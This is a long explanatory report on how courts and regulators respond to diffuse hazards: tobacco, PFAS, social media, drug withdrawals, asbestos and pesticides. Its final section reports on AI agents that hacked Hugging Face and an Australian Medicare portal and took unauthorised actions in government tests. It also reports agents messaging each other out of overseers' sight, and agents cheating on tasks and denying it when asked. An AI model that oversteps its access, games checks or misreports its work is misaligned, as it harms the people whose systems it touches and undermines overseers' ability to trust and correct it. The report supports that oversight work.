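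The federal government used these documents in its own 1999 suit. In August 2006 Judge Gladys Kessler ruled that the main cigarette companies had conspired for decades to deceive the public about disease, addiction and second-hand smoke. She banned descriptions such as "light" and "low tar" and ordered the companies to publish corrections. An earlier appeals ruling had prevented her from making them surrender $280 billion in past profits. The companies appealed over the wording of the corrections, which did not appear in newspapers and on television until November 2017.

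### PFAS and the C8 Science Panel

The litigation over PFAS began with Wilbur Tennant, a West Virginia farmer whose cattle were dying next to a DuPont landfill. Gaber and colleagues report that his suit, settled in 2001, established that DuPont had dumped more than 7,100 tons of sludge containing PFOA, which reached local water supplies. Discovery showed that DuPont and 3M had evidence of harm by 1976. The EPA relied on these documents, which contained information the companies had not given it, in its 2004 case against DuPont for withholding evidence.

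Tennant's lawyer, Robert Bilott, then represented people who had drunk the contaminated water in a class action, *Leach v. DuPont*. They faced the problem of general causation, because hardly anyone outside the companies had studied PFOA in people. In the 2004 settlement, the two sides agreed to let three independent epidemiologists, the C8 Science Panel, decide which diseases had a "probable link" to the chemical. DuPont paid for the research and agreed not to dispute general causation for any disease the panel linked to PFOA. In return, class members gave up the right to sue over any disease the panel did not link to it.

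In 2005 and 2006, 69,030 people answered questions about their health and most gave blood, for payments of up to $400 each. Their median PFOA level was about 28 nanograms per millilitre, compared with about 4 for Americans in general. Because exposure varied among them, the researchers could compare people with higher and lower levels, which would be impossible in a uniformly exposed population. By October 2012 the panel had found probable links to kidney cancer, testicular cancer, ulcerative colitis, thyroid disease, high cholesterol and high blood pressure in pregnancy. It found no probable link to dozens of other conditions, including diabetes and stroke.

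Plaintiffs still had to prove that exposure had caused their own illness. In the first trial, in 2015, DuPont argued that obesity had caused Carla Bartlett's kidney cancer, but the jury awarded her $1.6 million. Two more plaintiffs won larger sums. In 2017 DuPont and its former subsidiary Chemours settled the more than 3,500 remaining claims for $670.7 million, or about $190,000 each before legal fees.

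The panel is the best example in these cases of a settlement that produced new science. It worked because both sides had to commit to accepting its findings before they knew them. But the findings came 14 years after Tennant sued and about 60 years after DuPont began using PFOA in West Virginia.

### Whether courts can do a regulator's job

The economist Steven Shavell argued in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) that lawsuits work better than regulation when the company knows more about the danger than the government does, because the threat of damages makes the company use that knowledge. Regulation works better when the company could not pay for all the harm or would probably escape being sued. With diffuse hazards, the company usually knows more than the government but is also unlikely to be sued or able to pay for all the harm, so neither method works well alone,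 and Shavell favoured using them together.

Wendy Wagner, a legal scholar, made a stronger case for the courts in *When All Else Fails* (2007). She argued that regulators often lack the money and legal power to extract information that a company wants to hide, while a plaintiff's lawyer who earns a share of any damages has a strong incentive to look for it. The PFAS and cigarette documents both fit her argument well. In 1996 the FDA used company papers about nicotine to support its claim that it could regulate cigarettes as devices for delivering a drug. The Supreme Court ruled in 2000 that Congress had not given the agency the power to regulate cigarettes, and Congress granted that power in 2009.

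Critics reply that courts make poor regulators. Peter Huber argued in *Safety and the Second Best* (1985) that juries see the injured person but not the people the product helped, so they are too hard on new technologies that may be safer than the old ones. The morning-sickness drug Bendectin supports his view. Its maker withdrew it in 1983 after hundreds of suits claimed that it caused birth defects, although the company won nearly all of them and large studies found no such effect. The FDA approved the same combination of ingredients again in 2013, so pregnant women in the United States went 30 years without an effective approved treatment for morning sickness.

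In *Regulation through Litigation* (2002), a collection he edited, Kip Viscusi objected that the tobacco settlement's payments worked like a cigarette tax, negotiated in private by state officials and companies without a vote by any legislature. That description is fair, but Congress had repeatedly exempted tobacco from safety laws, so the realistic alternative in 1998 was probably no national restriction.

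Secret settlements are a problem for Wagner's argument, because regulators cannot learn from documents they cannot see. When Purdue paid Kentucky $24 million in 2015 to settle claims over OxyContin, the agreement required the state's lawyers to destroy their copies of millions of pages. A plaintiff with large medical bills may sensibly accept more money in return for silence, but then other patients and their doctors are not warned. The public benefits of discovery therefore depend on whether a judge or a government insists on disclosure.

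### Social media and minors

The current test is litigation in which plaintiffs allege that Instagram, Facebook, YouTube, TikTok and Snapchat harm children, with features such as endless feeds that are addictive by design and contribute to depression and other illnesses. Specific causation is very difficult to prove because these illnesses are common, have many causes, and may lead young people to use social media more. Also, few teenagers have never been exposed to social media.

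More than 3,000 social media addiction cases are before California's state courts, and a similar number are in a combined federal proceeding (Bansal, 2026, *Social Media Addiction Cases Are Settling Before Trial. What Does It Mean?*). The plaintiffs aimed their claims at the design of the apps instead of at particular posts. The companies argued that Section 230, a 1996 law that generally shields websites from liability for what their users post, protected them. In August 2026 a federal appeals court rejected that defence and let the federal cases continue (Mion, 2026, *Meta, other companies must face thousands of lawsuits*).

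Judges in both proceedings planned to try a few "bellwether" cases to gauge how juries would react to the rest. In the first, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google liable on 25 March 2026 for harm to a 20-year-old woman known as K.G.M., and the companies were ordered to pay $6 million. TikTok and Snap had settled just before the trial. The judge refused in June to overturn the verdict, and both companies appealed in July, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026).

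No other individual plaintiff had reached a verdict by early November. The plaintiff in a trial planned for July settled with TikTok, YouTube and Snap, then dropped the case against Meta. All four companies settled on confidential terms with two teenagers whose joint trial was due to open in November. Eric Goldman, a law professor quoted by Bansal, points out that these settlements defeat the purpose of bellwether trials, because nobody learns how often plaintiffs would win or what their cases are worth. One win in one trial is statistically compatible with almost any chance of success above 2.5 per cent, even if the case had been chosen at random.

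Another law professor, Gregory Dickinson, told Bansal that the companies had decent defences on causation but were settling cases they might win to avoid a massive verdict. If he is right, the threat of damages is affecting the companies even though the science is unsettled. That could protect children sooner or make companies pay for harm they did not cause.

State governments have obtained more through lawsuits than individuals have, as they did with cigarettes. In March a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misleading the public about children's safety. In August Judge Bryan Biedscheid ruled that the company had created a public nuisance, which means interfering with a community's health or safety, and ordered it to pay another $567 million. *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* (Huamani and Schuettler, 2026) reports that he compared Meta's platforms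 to factories and the psychological harm to pollution. He also limited under-18s to 90 hours a month on the platforms. The order covers only New Mexico and sets no deadline for the changes. Meta said it would appeal.

On 26 August 2026, in the second week of a federal trial brought by four states, Meta settled with 52 attorneys general for up to $17.1 billion without admitting wrongdoing. *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (Ruwitch, 2026) reports that Meta will pay over ten years and will limit under-18s to two hours a day and block them from midnight to 6 a.m., unless a parent lifts the restrictions. The judge approved the deal the same day. The states had sued in 2023, so they obtained enforceable limits in three years, whereas the 1998 cigarette settlement came 44 years after the first suits.

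According to Bansal and Hendrix (2026), in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*, Meta will owe about $5 billion of the total only if TikTok, YouTube and Snap accept similar duties, in which case it must also tighten its own limits. Meta has publicly urged its rivals to follow, much as American CFC producers came to favour international rules that would also bind their European competitors. The guaranteed $12 billion would be worth about $9.3 billion today if Meta paid it in equal annual amounts, at a 5 per cent discount rate. The settlement leaves endless scrolling in place, and claims by individuals and school districts continue.

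Discovery has again produced evidence that outsiders could not have obtained. In October 2025, plaintiffs' lawyers first showed in open court several internal documents in which the companies discussed links between their platforms and poor mental health, according to Bloomberg Government's *New Social Media Company Documents Revealed as Case Nears Trial* (2025). At the federal trial, the states questioned the head of Instagram, Adam Mosseri, about a feature that encouraged teenagers to take a break. They said he had promoted it publicly although few teenagers used it. They also revealed that Instagram's in-house lawyers had removed data from a presentation on teenage safety to reduce his risk of litigation, according to Law360. Mosseri testified that he had not known this.

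That episode shows how the threat of discovery can discourage a company from recording what it knows. The public record is also incomplete. *Meta didn't engage in evidence destruction in social media case* (Yuan, 2026) reports that in January a federal judge found that Meta had not tried to destroy evidence by editing internal documents. The judge let Meta keep some communications confidential if it handed over complete versions of the documents. But the judge in the states' trial called some of Meta's redactions "entirely inappropriate", and in September other plaintiffs asked for an independent review of what it was withholding. An auditor will check whether Meta keeps its promises to the states, but Bansal and Hendrix quote a researcher who expects the audit reports to stay confidential, so parents and outside scientists will probably not see the data.

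## What statistical studies say predicts faster action

The history of a single hazard cannot show which cause of delay mattered most, because several were usually present at once. With asbestos, disease took a long time to appear, manufacturers were secretive, and the legal standard for regulation was demanding. Some researchers have therefore compared many decisions of one kind, such as drug withdrawals or national asbestos bans, to find what the early or strict ones had in common.

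Only some of these studies measure how long regulators took to respond to a hazard. Studies of drug withdrawals record when harm was first reported and when the drug left the market. Studies of pesticides record whether the EPA banned a use but not how long it took, and studies of drug approval measure how soon a company could start selling a drug.

### Drug withdrawals

*Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* (Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson, 2016) examines prescription medicines that companies or regulators withdrew because of side effects. The researchers found the 462 products by searching World Health Organization lists, regulators' websites, textbooks and medical journals. All but one left the market between 1953 and 2013. For each, the researchers recorded the year of launch, the year of the first published report of the side effect and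 the year of the first withdrawal in any country.

| Median interval | All 462 products | Products launched after 1960 |
|---|---|---|
| Launch to first reported reaction | 8 years | 4 years |
| First reported reaction to first withdrawal | 6 years | 3 years |
| Launch to first withdrawal | 18 years | 10 years |

The delay after the first report was between 1 and 15 years for the middle half of the 462 products. These figures may overstate some delays, because a doctor's report on one patient may be too weak to count as a credible warning.

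Part of the drop from 6 years to 3 comes from the method, which counts only drugs that have already been withdrawn. Suppose a drug is equally likely to stay on sale for any whole number of years from 1 to 30 after the first report. A researcher working in 2014 would see every withdrawal among drugs with a first report in 1970, and the median delay would be 15.5 years. Among drugs with a first report in 2004, the researcher would see only withdrawals that took ten years or less, and the median would be 5.5 years, even though regulators had not become any faster.

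Onakpoya and colleagues found that the delay between the first report of a side effect and a drug's withdrawal did not consistently shorten among drugs launched after 1960. Newer drugs did leave the market sooner after launch, but mainly because the first report came sooner. Drugs whose side effects were reported early were not withdrawn any faster after the first report.

Drug regulators often acted on weak evidence, far less than the EPA needed to ban asbestos. In 330 withdrawals, or 71 per cent, the best available evidence was case reports, in which doctors describe individual patients. Only 33 withdrawals were based on randomised trials or systematic reviews. The share based on case reports fell from 85 per cent for drugs launched in the 1950s to 35 per cent for those launched from 2000 to 2008, although the later group contains only 26 products.

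The study's main weakness is that it includes only drugs that were eventually withdrawn. Suppose two regulators each face 100 dangerous drugs. Regulator A withdraws the worst 20 after two years and leaves the other 80 on sale permanently, while regulator B withdraws all 100 after four years. In a study of withdrawn drugs, A would appear twice as fast as B.

*Delays in the post-marketing withdrawal of drugs* (Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson, 2015) had earlier used a similar method to study 95 drugs that companies or regulators had withdrawn because of deaths. A reported death did not reliably bring quick action. Of the 81 drugs launched after 1950, 38 per cent left the market within a year of the first reported death, but 47 per cent stayed for more than two years. The first recorded death from the painkiller metamizole was in 1952, but no country withdrew it until Norway and Sweden did in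 1974.

The delay averaged 4 years when patients died at normal doses and 13 years when they died of overdoses. Officials may have blamed the users, as many did with OxyContin. They may also have judged that a drug was worth keeping if it was safe at the right dose. The 13-year average rests on only 12 drugs, so one extreme case could distort it. The sedative phenobarbital stayed on sale for 56 years between a fatal poisoning in 1929 and its first withdrawal, in Sweden, in 1985. If it was one of the 12, the other 11 averaged about 9 years:

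(12 × 13 − 56) ÷ 11 ≈ 9

The researchers had no data on steps regulators took before a withdrawal, such as compulsory warnings. Some of these drugs may therefore have had a binding restriction years earlier than the study suggests.

Comparing drugs for the same condition removes some of the differences between products. Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2016), in *Post-marketing withdrawal of anti-obesity medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*, examined 25 slimming drugs. The median delay from first report of harm to withdrawal was half a year for drugs that damaged the heart and 7 years for drugs that caused abuse or dependence. The heart damage was often unusual, such as diseased valves, so the drug was an obvious suspect, whereas dependence was easier to blame on the patient.

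But the addictive drugs were also mostly older, and 13 addictive drugs and eight that damaged the heart are too few to separate the effect of age from that of the type of harm. The paper also reports an overall median delay of 11 years, although the dates in its table give a median of about 4. Those dates still support the contrast between heart damage and dependence.

### National asbestos bans

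*Must countries shoulder the burden of mesothelioma to ban asbestos?* (Chimed-Ochir, Rath and colleagues, 2022) compared 198 countries, 54 of which banned asbestos between 1991 and 2019. It tested whether bans were more common where governments sent the World Health Organization reports of deaths from mesothelioma, a cancer caused mainly by asbestos.

| | Banned asbestos | Did not ban it | Share with a ban |
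|---|---|---|---|
| Reported mesothelioma deaths | 48 | 54 | 47% |
| Reported none | 6 | 90 | 6% |

Countries that reported the disease were about 7.5 times as likely to have a ban. The odds ratio is larger:

(48 ÷ 54) ÷ (6 ÷ 90) ≈ 13.3

It rose to 14.1 (95 per cent confidence interval 5.3 to 37.9) after adjustment for each country's estimated death rate from mesothelioma. Each additional death per million people a year, measured over the five years before a ban, raised the odds of a ban by 26 per cent. Five additional deaths per million would roughly triple the odds (1.26⁵ ≈ 3.2).

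The odds ratio of 14.1 is weak evidence that reporting mesothelioma leads to an asbestos ban, because a country counted as reporting the disease even if its first report came after the ban. The World Health Organization's database had no category for mesothelioma before 1994. A government that banned asbestos in 1993 and reported its first deaths in 1996 would appear to support the theory, although its reports could not have led to the ban. Chimed-Ochir and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate cause from effect. The death rates are better evidence because they predate the ban, but they are modelled estimates and may be badly wrong for poorer countries.

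National wealth could also explain much of the pattern, because rich countries have more pathologists to diagnose mesothelioma and more money to replace asbestos. The study did not adjust for income. In addition, the EU required every member state to ban asbestos by January 2005, and its members generally keep good death records. Their bans would strengthen the correlation even where local deaths did not influence the decision.

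Several countries do not fit the pattern. Namibia and Botswana had high estimated death rates but reported no cases and had not banned asbestos. Canada, South Africa and Turkey banned it late despite relatively high death rates. All three had produced and exported asbestos, so organised producers may have delayed the bans.

Earlier comparisons found similar differences. *Why some, but not all, countries have banned asbestos* (Paek and Bahk, 2012) reported 4.59 mesothelioma deaths per million people in countries with a ban and 1.83 in countries without one. Bans also tended to spread between European neighbours. But *Recent Mortality from Pleural Mesothelioma, Historical Patterns of Asbestos Use* (2008), which covered 31 countries, found that asbestos use had begun to fall before the bans. Governments may have waited until the industry was weak, as in Taiwan.

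Treaties may also affect how quickly countries act. In an earlier analysis that Chimed-Ochir and colleagues cite, some of the same researchers followed 99 countries from 1989 to 2018. The 26 countries that ratified both the International Labour Organization's convention on asbestos and the Basel Convention on hazardous waste took 8.9 years on average to adopt an asbestos ban, compared with 16.9 years for the others.

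After adjusting for how effective each government was, the researchers estimated that, among countries without a ban, those that had ratified both treaties adopted one at about 42 times the rate of the others (a hazard ratio of 41.8).

The 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 4.5 to 383.3. Intervals this wide usually mean that there were very few events to compare. If one group of countries adopted a bans and the other adopted b, the interval in a simple comparison extends above and below the estimate by a factor of about:

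e^(1.96 × √(1/a + 1/b))

If one group had 20 bans and the other had only one, the interval would extend by a factor of about 7.5 above and below the estimate. The published interval extends by a factor of about 9, so the published estimate is even less precise. The data support the conclusion that ratifying countries banned asbestos sooner, but not any particular figure for how much sooner.

Even a precise estimate would not show that the treaties caused the bans. A government that already plans to ban asbestos gives up little by ratifying a treaty about it, so the countries most willing to ban it may ratify first. The EU's deadline is better evidence that an outside obligation can produce a ban, because it also applied to members that had not banned asbestos on their own.

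### Pesticides and the weight of a scattered victim

*The Determinants of Pesticide Regulation* (Cropper, Evans and colleagues, 1992) examined the EPA's decisions on 19 pesticides that caused cancer in laboratory animals. The agency decided separately on each pesticide's use on each crop, and banned 96 of the 245 uses it reviewed between 1975 and 1989. Because the EPA had published estimates of risks and costs and recorded who commented on each proposal, the researchers could estimate how each factor changed the probability of a ban. Three of them summarised the results in the magazine *Resources* in 1991.

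| Factor | Change in the probability of a ban |
|---|---|
| Environmental groups commented | +49 percentage points |
| Growers' organisations commented | −27 points |
| Academics commented | −19 points |
| The pesticide harmed reproduction | about +15 points |
| Each extra $1 million in growers' first-year losses | about −1 point |

The academics apparently commented mostly on behalf of growers or manufacturers. The EPA considered growers' losses as well as risk, rather than applying a single risk cutoff. It banned 44 uses of the fungicide captan, some of which posed almost no risk, because growers would have lost almost nothing by giving them up.

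Cropper and colleagues also calculated how large a loss the EPA was implicitly willing to impose on growers to prevent one case of cancer. They compared the effect of cancer risk on its decisions with the effect of growers' losses:

Implied value in $ millions = (effect of risk ÷ effect of losses) × years of exposure × 1,000,000 ÷ people exposed

Here the effect of risk is for one extra cancer per million people over a lifetime, and the effect of losses is for $1 million. For workers who apply pesticides, the result was about $35 million:

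(0.00067 ÷ 0.066) × 35 × 1,000,000 ÷ 10,000 ≈ 35.5

For consumers who eat the residues on food, the same calculation gave only $60,000. The EPA therefore appeared to give a worker's cancer nearly 600 times as much weight as a consumer's.

Consumers nevertheless accounted for most of the expected harm. For the median use, the added lifetime risk of cancer was 1 in 100,000 for a worker and 2.3 in 100 million for a consumer. With 10,000 workers and 210 million consumers exposed, the expected toll was about 0.1 cancers in workers and 5 in consumers. Cropper and colleagues suggest that the EPA cared more about the workers because each faced a larger risk and because they were easier to identify. If so, officials give less weight to harm that is spread thinly across many people, even after they have measured it.

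The size of that disadvantage is very uncertain. The researchers assumed that 10,000 workers applied each pesticide, but if the real number were 1,000, the value per case would be ten times as high. The standard error of the $35.5 million estimate was $19.5 million, so a 95 per cent confidence interval would include zero. The effect of risk to consumers was statistically significant in only one of the three main versions of the analysis. Officials also knew that the estimates of this risk were deliberately pessimistic, so they had good reason to discount them.

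The effects of the comments are hard to interpret because groups chose where to comment. Environmental groups were more likely to comment when the EPA had already proposed a ban. Their earlier lobbying may have led to the proposal, or they may have concentrated on cases they expected to win. They commented on none of the 75 uses the EPA considered under Anne Burford, a Reagan appointee whom many people thought unsympathetic to their cause.

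The results are also probably less precise than they appear, because the researchers treated every decision as independent even though decisions about the same pesticide have much in common. Captan and two other pesticides, EDB and DBCP, accounted for 74 of the 96 bans. The EPA also had no estimate of workers' cancer risk for 116 of the 245 uses, often because the laboratory data were unreliable.

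*An analysis of regulatory decisions on food-use pesticides* (Newcomb, 2012) covers a much larger set of decisions, on whether the EPA should re-register 2,722 uses of pre-1984 pesticides. An extra $500,000 in spending on a pesticide raised its chance of re-registration by about 2 per cent. Spending could reflect either the pesticide's usefulness or its maker's influence. Monsanto and Dow were the companies most likely to have their uses re-registered, even after Newcomb accounted for spending and dietary risk.

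Health risks had less effect on bans. Uses that exceeded the EPA's level of concern for infants and children were over 10 per cent more likely to lose their registration, but this result was only weakly significant. Dietary risk to the whole population had no statistically significant effect, and media coverage had no apparent effect. The EPA responded to dietary risks more by reducing exposure than by banning pesticides, so a study that counted only bans would miss part of the agency's response.

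### Drug approvals and deadlines

In 2002, the political scientist Daniel Carpenter studied the FDA's review times for 450 drugs. The agency approved a drug faster when the richest patient organisation for the disease it treated had more money and when the media covered the disease more. The number of patient groups also affected the speed, though not proportionally. Review times did not change noticeably with the party or ideology of the president or Congress.

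These results concern drug approval rather than restriction. Patients waiting for a drug know who they are and can organise, unlike people whom a product will harm in 20 years. The same patient groups might slow a restriction if their members wanted to keep taking the drug.

Carpenter later found much stronger evidence that deadlines affect timing. Under a 1992 law, the FDA collected fees from drug companies but risked losing the money if it did not review nine out of ten applications on time. It had six months for drugs that offered an important advance and 12 months for others. Congress cut the 12-month deadline to 10 months in 1997. In *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) compared the timing of 1,034 approvals before and after these changes.

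Approvals bunched just before the deadlines. With a six-month deadline, the approval rate in the sixth month was about eight times the rate in the fourth and nearly twelve times the rate in the eighth. There was no such bunching before the law. When the deadline for ordinary drugs moved from 12 months to 10, the bunching moved too. The deadlines almost certainly caused this, because nothing about the drugs themselves would have shifted so many approvals from the twelfth month to the tenth when the rule changed.

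Hurried decisions may have been worse. Among 337 drugs, those the FDA approved in the last two months before a deadline had 3.27 times the odds of later needing the agency's most serious safety warning and 6.92 times the odds of being withdrawn for safety reasons. Carpenter and colleagues suggest that officials had too little time to discuss labels and plan for known risks.

This part of the evidence is less secure, because reviews of drugs that were harder to assess may have been more likely to run until the deadline. Safety withdrawals are also rare. Onakpoya and colleagues cite a rate of about 3 per cent for the United States and Canada, at which only about ten of the 337 drugs would have been withdrawn. An earlier article by Carpenter and two colleagues on the same question led to a dispute with FDA officials, and the three published corrected estimates.

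None of these researchers tested a deadline for restricting a product. The FDA faced an immediate penalty for being late, while any penalty for approving an unsafe drug would come years later. An agency with a deadline for reviewing a suspect chemical might rush either to restrict it or to clear it, depending on which mistake would bring the heavier penalty.

### Comparing the predictors

The cost of regulation to producers is the predictor with the most consistent support. In both the 1992 and 2012 studies, pesticide uses that were worth more to growers were more likely to remain legal, and companies gave up CFC spray cans quickly because replacements were cheap. The evidence on media coverage is mixed. Coverage was associated with faster drug approvals but had no apparent effect on pesticide decisions. Journalists may have more influence when they report on sick people who want a treatment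 than when they report on a chemical with no known victims.

The drug and pesticide studies all looked at products that an agency already had the power to remove, so they cannot show how agencies get that power. Lack of that power was the main obstacle to regulating cigarettes. Evidence on how agencies get it comes from individual histories, such as that of the 1938 drug act.

A better test would follow every product that had attracted a credible warning by a certain date, including those that stayed unrestricted. The treaty researchers did something similar across countries for a single product, but none of these studies did so for a wide range of products.

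Evidence counts as causal in the table only if an outside change altered the predictor and researchers could see what happened next. Correlational evidence shows that the predictor and the outcome went together across many decisions. For some predictors, the only evidence is individual cases.

| Candidate predictor | Study or case | Result | Type of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline with a penalty | Carpenter and colleagues | Approvals bunched before deadlines | Causal for approval timing, correlational for later safety problems, untested for restrictions |
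| Official reports of a signature disease | Chimed-Ochir and colleagues | 14.1 times the odds of an asbestos ban | Correlational, and some reports may have followed the ban |
| Higher death rate | Chimed-Ochir and colleagues | 26% higher odds of a ban per extra death per million | Correlational |
| Ratification of two treaties | Analysis of 99 countries | Hazard ratio of 41.8, very imprecise | Correlational, and willing countries may ratify first |
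| Earlier detection of harm | Onakpoya and colleagues, 462 drugs | Earlier withdrawal after launch, but no faster response to the first report | Correlational, withdrawn drugs only |
| Deaths at normal doses | Onakpoya and colleagues, 95 drugs | Average delay of 4 years, compared with 13 for overdoses | Correlational, with only 12 overdose drugs |
| Larger risk to a small, identifiable group | Cropper and colleagues | Far more weight for workers than for consumers | Correlational, very imprecise |
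| Low cost to producers | Cropper and colleagues; Newcomb | More bans where growers had less to lose | Correlational |
| Organised support for a ban | Cropper and colleagues | Probability of a ban 49 points higher | Correlational, and groups may choose cases they expect to win |
| Media coverage | Carpenter; Newcomb | Faster drug approval, but no apparent effect on pesticides | Correlational, conflicting |
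| Visible disaster with a bill ready | 1938 drug act | New law within eight months | Cases only |
| Producers who expect to profit from a substitute | CFCs and leaded petrol | Major producers accepted or supported limits | Cases only |

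## Which harms from AI agents would be noticed quickly

An AI agent is an AI system that does multi-step tasks by using software tools, with little human approval of each step. A chatbot can answer a question about a company's accounts, while an agent can correct an entry, email the supplier and report that it has finished. When an agent breaks into somebody's computers, the victim has good reason to investigate. Small mistakes spread over millions of routine tasks are harder to notice, like the extra heart attacks caused by the painkiller rofecoxib, which doctors could not tell apart from ordinary ones.

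Software developers are among the heaviest users of AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which more than 70 per cent of developers reported using AI every day. At the software company the paper studied, AI wrote about 90 per cent of proposed code changes by April 2026. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code from 224 organisations, many of them AI developers, and found traces of AI in 17 per cent of proposed changes by the end of the study. The true share could be higher, because AI can help with code without leaving a trace. These figures include tools that only suggest a line or two, and good figures for agents alone, or for other occupations, are scarce.

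### Acute and diffuse harms

An agent can cause acute harm by deleting a customer database, paying the wrong account or entering a computer system without permission. The victim can usually show that something went wrong, even if it takes longer to establish that an agent was responsible.

Diffuse harms from agents include small errors, shortcuts and omissions. An agent may write code that passes its tests but fails on unusual data, or summarise a contract without mentioning that it could not open an appendix. Suppose an agent that orders office supplies misses a discount, costing each of a million small businesses $5. The businesses lose $5 million in total, but none would pay an accountant to look for a $5 loss.

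### Three incidents in the summer of 2026

The best-documented acute incidents of 2026 became public within days or months.

| Incident | Began | Who noticed first | Became public | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breach of an Australian Medicare portal | 19 June | OpenAI, by 12 August | 24 September | 97 days |
| Break-in at Hugging Face | 11 July | Hugging Face, by 16 July | 16 July (OpenAI's role on 21 July) | 5 days (10 for OpenAI's role) |
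| UK government test | 25 July | The testers, on 28 July | 4 August | 10 days |

In July, while OpenAI was testing how well several models with reduced safeguards could hack, agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that about 1,200 agents had communicated with each other, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 700 of them joined the attack, and they obtained some private data and passwords.

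Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion three days before OpenAI's own security alert. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company linked its agents to the break-in on 20 July and said so publicly the next day. In late May, an internal team had seen an agent using an unauthorised message board and reaching the internet without permission, but the managers who handled a related security problem in early July did not understand what this meant.

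The Medicare breach took much longer to come out. OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards, to research medical spending. The agent got into the portal that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public files. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages that the government released to parliament to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI found the breach while reviewing "billions" of past training and evaluation runs, and its security team had documented it by 12 August. On 10 September the company emailed the responsible agency's inbox for security tips from the public. Staff opened the message the next afternoon, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office.

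OpenAI therefore knew about the breach for at least 43 of the 97 days. SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) reports that when the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced the breach, he said that "no personal information is believed to have been accessed at this stage". The damage was apparently small, which may be why the agency did not notice the breach on its own.

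The third incident happened at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise in which testers had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off some safeguards. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project, but the project's maintainer refused it. AISI stopped every run within about an hour of its first alert and found no resulting harm. It published its account on 4 August, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

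Two of the three incidents happened in hacking tests, and the third, the Medicare breach, apparently happened in a training or evaluation run. They are good evidence of what agents can do with reduced safeguards and of how long organisations take to notice. But none happened while a customer was using an agent for ordinary work, so they cannot show how often a customer's agent would do something similar.

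The delays in the table may also be shorter than is typical, because undisclosed incidents cannot appear there. In September, Fortune (2026) described how AI agents had been exchanging messages on a German wiki. The wiki's moderators noticed the pages and began deleting them in June. Researchers inferred that OpenAI had learned of the activity and shut the agents down, because the messages stopped abruptly after visitors linked to the company looked at the site. OpenAI apparently decided not to disclose the episode, and the public did not learn of its connection for months.

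Some evidence from one company suggests that few severe incidents remain hidden. After four cybersecurity tests of its models led to unauthorised access to real systems, Anthropic searched old transcripts for similar cases. Claude reviewed 9.2 million transcripts that a first scan had flagged, and found the four known incidents but no others as serious. The result depends on Claude's ability to recognise misconduct by other copies of Claude, though it is reassuring that it found all four known incidents.

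### A million tasks at Gray Swan's cheating rates

Diffuse harm is harder to count, but tests of cheating give some idea of its possible scale. In December 2026, Gray Swan, a startup that sells AI security services, launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests. An agent cheats in these tests if it passes the check on its work without doing the job properly, or crosses a boundary to finish the job. The tracker reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the best of the 20 models tested, cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the worst, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, cheated in 62.8 per cent.

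In one of the test runs that Faisal describes, an agent had to free space on a shared computer. It deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report. In a real office, the other team would discover the loss but might never learn what caused it.

For a million tasks comparable to those in the test, the two rates would give:

Best model: 1,000,000 × 0.008 = 8,000 cheats

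Worst model: 1,000,000 × 0.628 = 628,000 cheats

Ordinary tasks are probably not comparable. Gray Swan's researchers wrote the scenarios to find out whether agents would cheat, so each scenario had to offer a chance to do so. Much everyday work offers no shortcut worth taking. A better estimate for ordinary use would be:

Cheats = tasks × share of tasks with a tempting shortcut × rate of cheating when tempted

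If one task in 100 offers such a shortcut, the totals for a million tasks fall to 80 for the best model and 6,280 for the worst. Nobody knows what share of real tasks offer one. The rates also depend on which scenarios the researchers chose, because each rate is an average over 25 of them. A model that cheated a fifth of the time in one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 0.8 per cent.

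Gray Swan has a commercial interest in these results, because companies that worry about their agents are more likely to buy its services. It also keeps the test questions private, which is a sensible way to stop developers from training models on them but prevents outsiders from judging how realistic they are. Government testers, however, have found the same behaviour. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that AISI tested five leading models on hacking tasks and that all five cheated without being prompted to. Most would not admit it when asked, so a user cannot rely on asking the agent whether it did the work properly.

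Even thousands of extra faults could escape notice if they were spread over many businesses. Suppose 2 per cent of tasks go wrong when people do them, and a model adds the 6,280 faults per million from the example. Someone with records of all million tasks would expect about 20,000 faults, give or take about 140, and would see the increase at once. A business with 1,000 tasks would expect 20 faults and get about 26, which could easily be chance. Both calculations assume that someone recognises each fault.

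Users report some misconduct. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* has collected 3,607 complaints about agents from public posts. An AI model rated about 79 per cent of them negligible or minor and 3.4 per cent (121 cases) severe. Nobody has verified the complaints, and they can't be used to calculate a rate because the number of tasks behind them is unknown. Like voluntary reports of drug side effects, they also miss problems that users never notice, such as omissions.

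### Evidence against large hidden harm

If agents were quietly doing bad work on a large scale, a company that relied on them heavily should eventually see the consequences. A study by He and colleagues followed 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026 at a company that told its developers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. Average proposed changes per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

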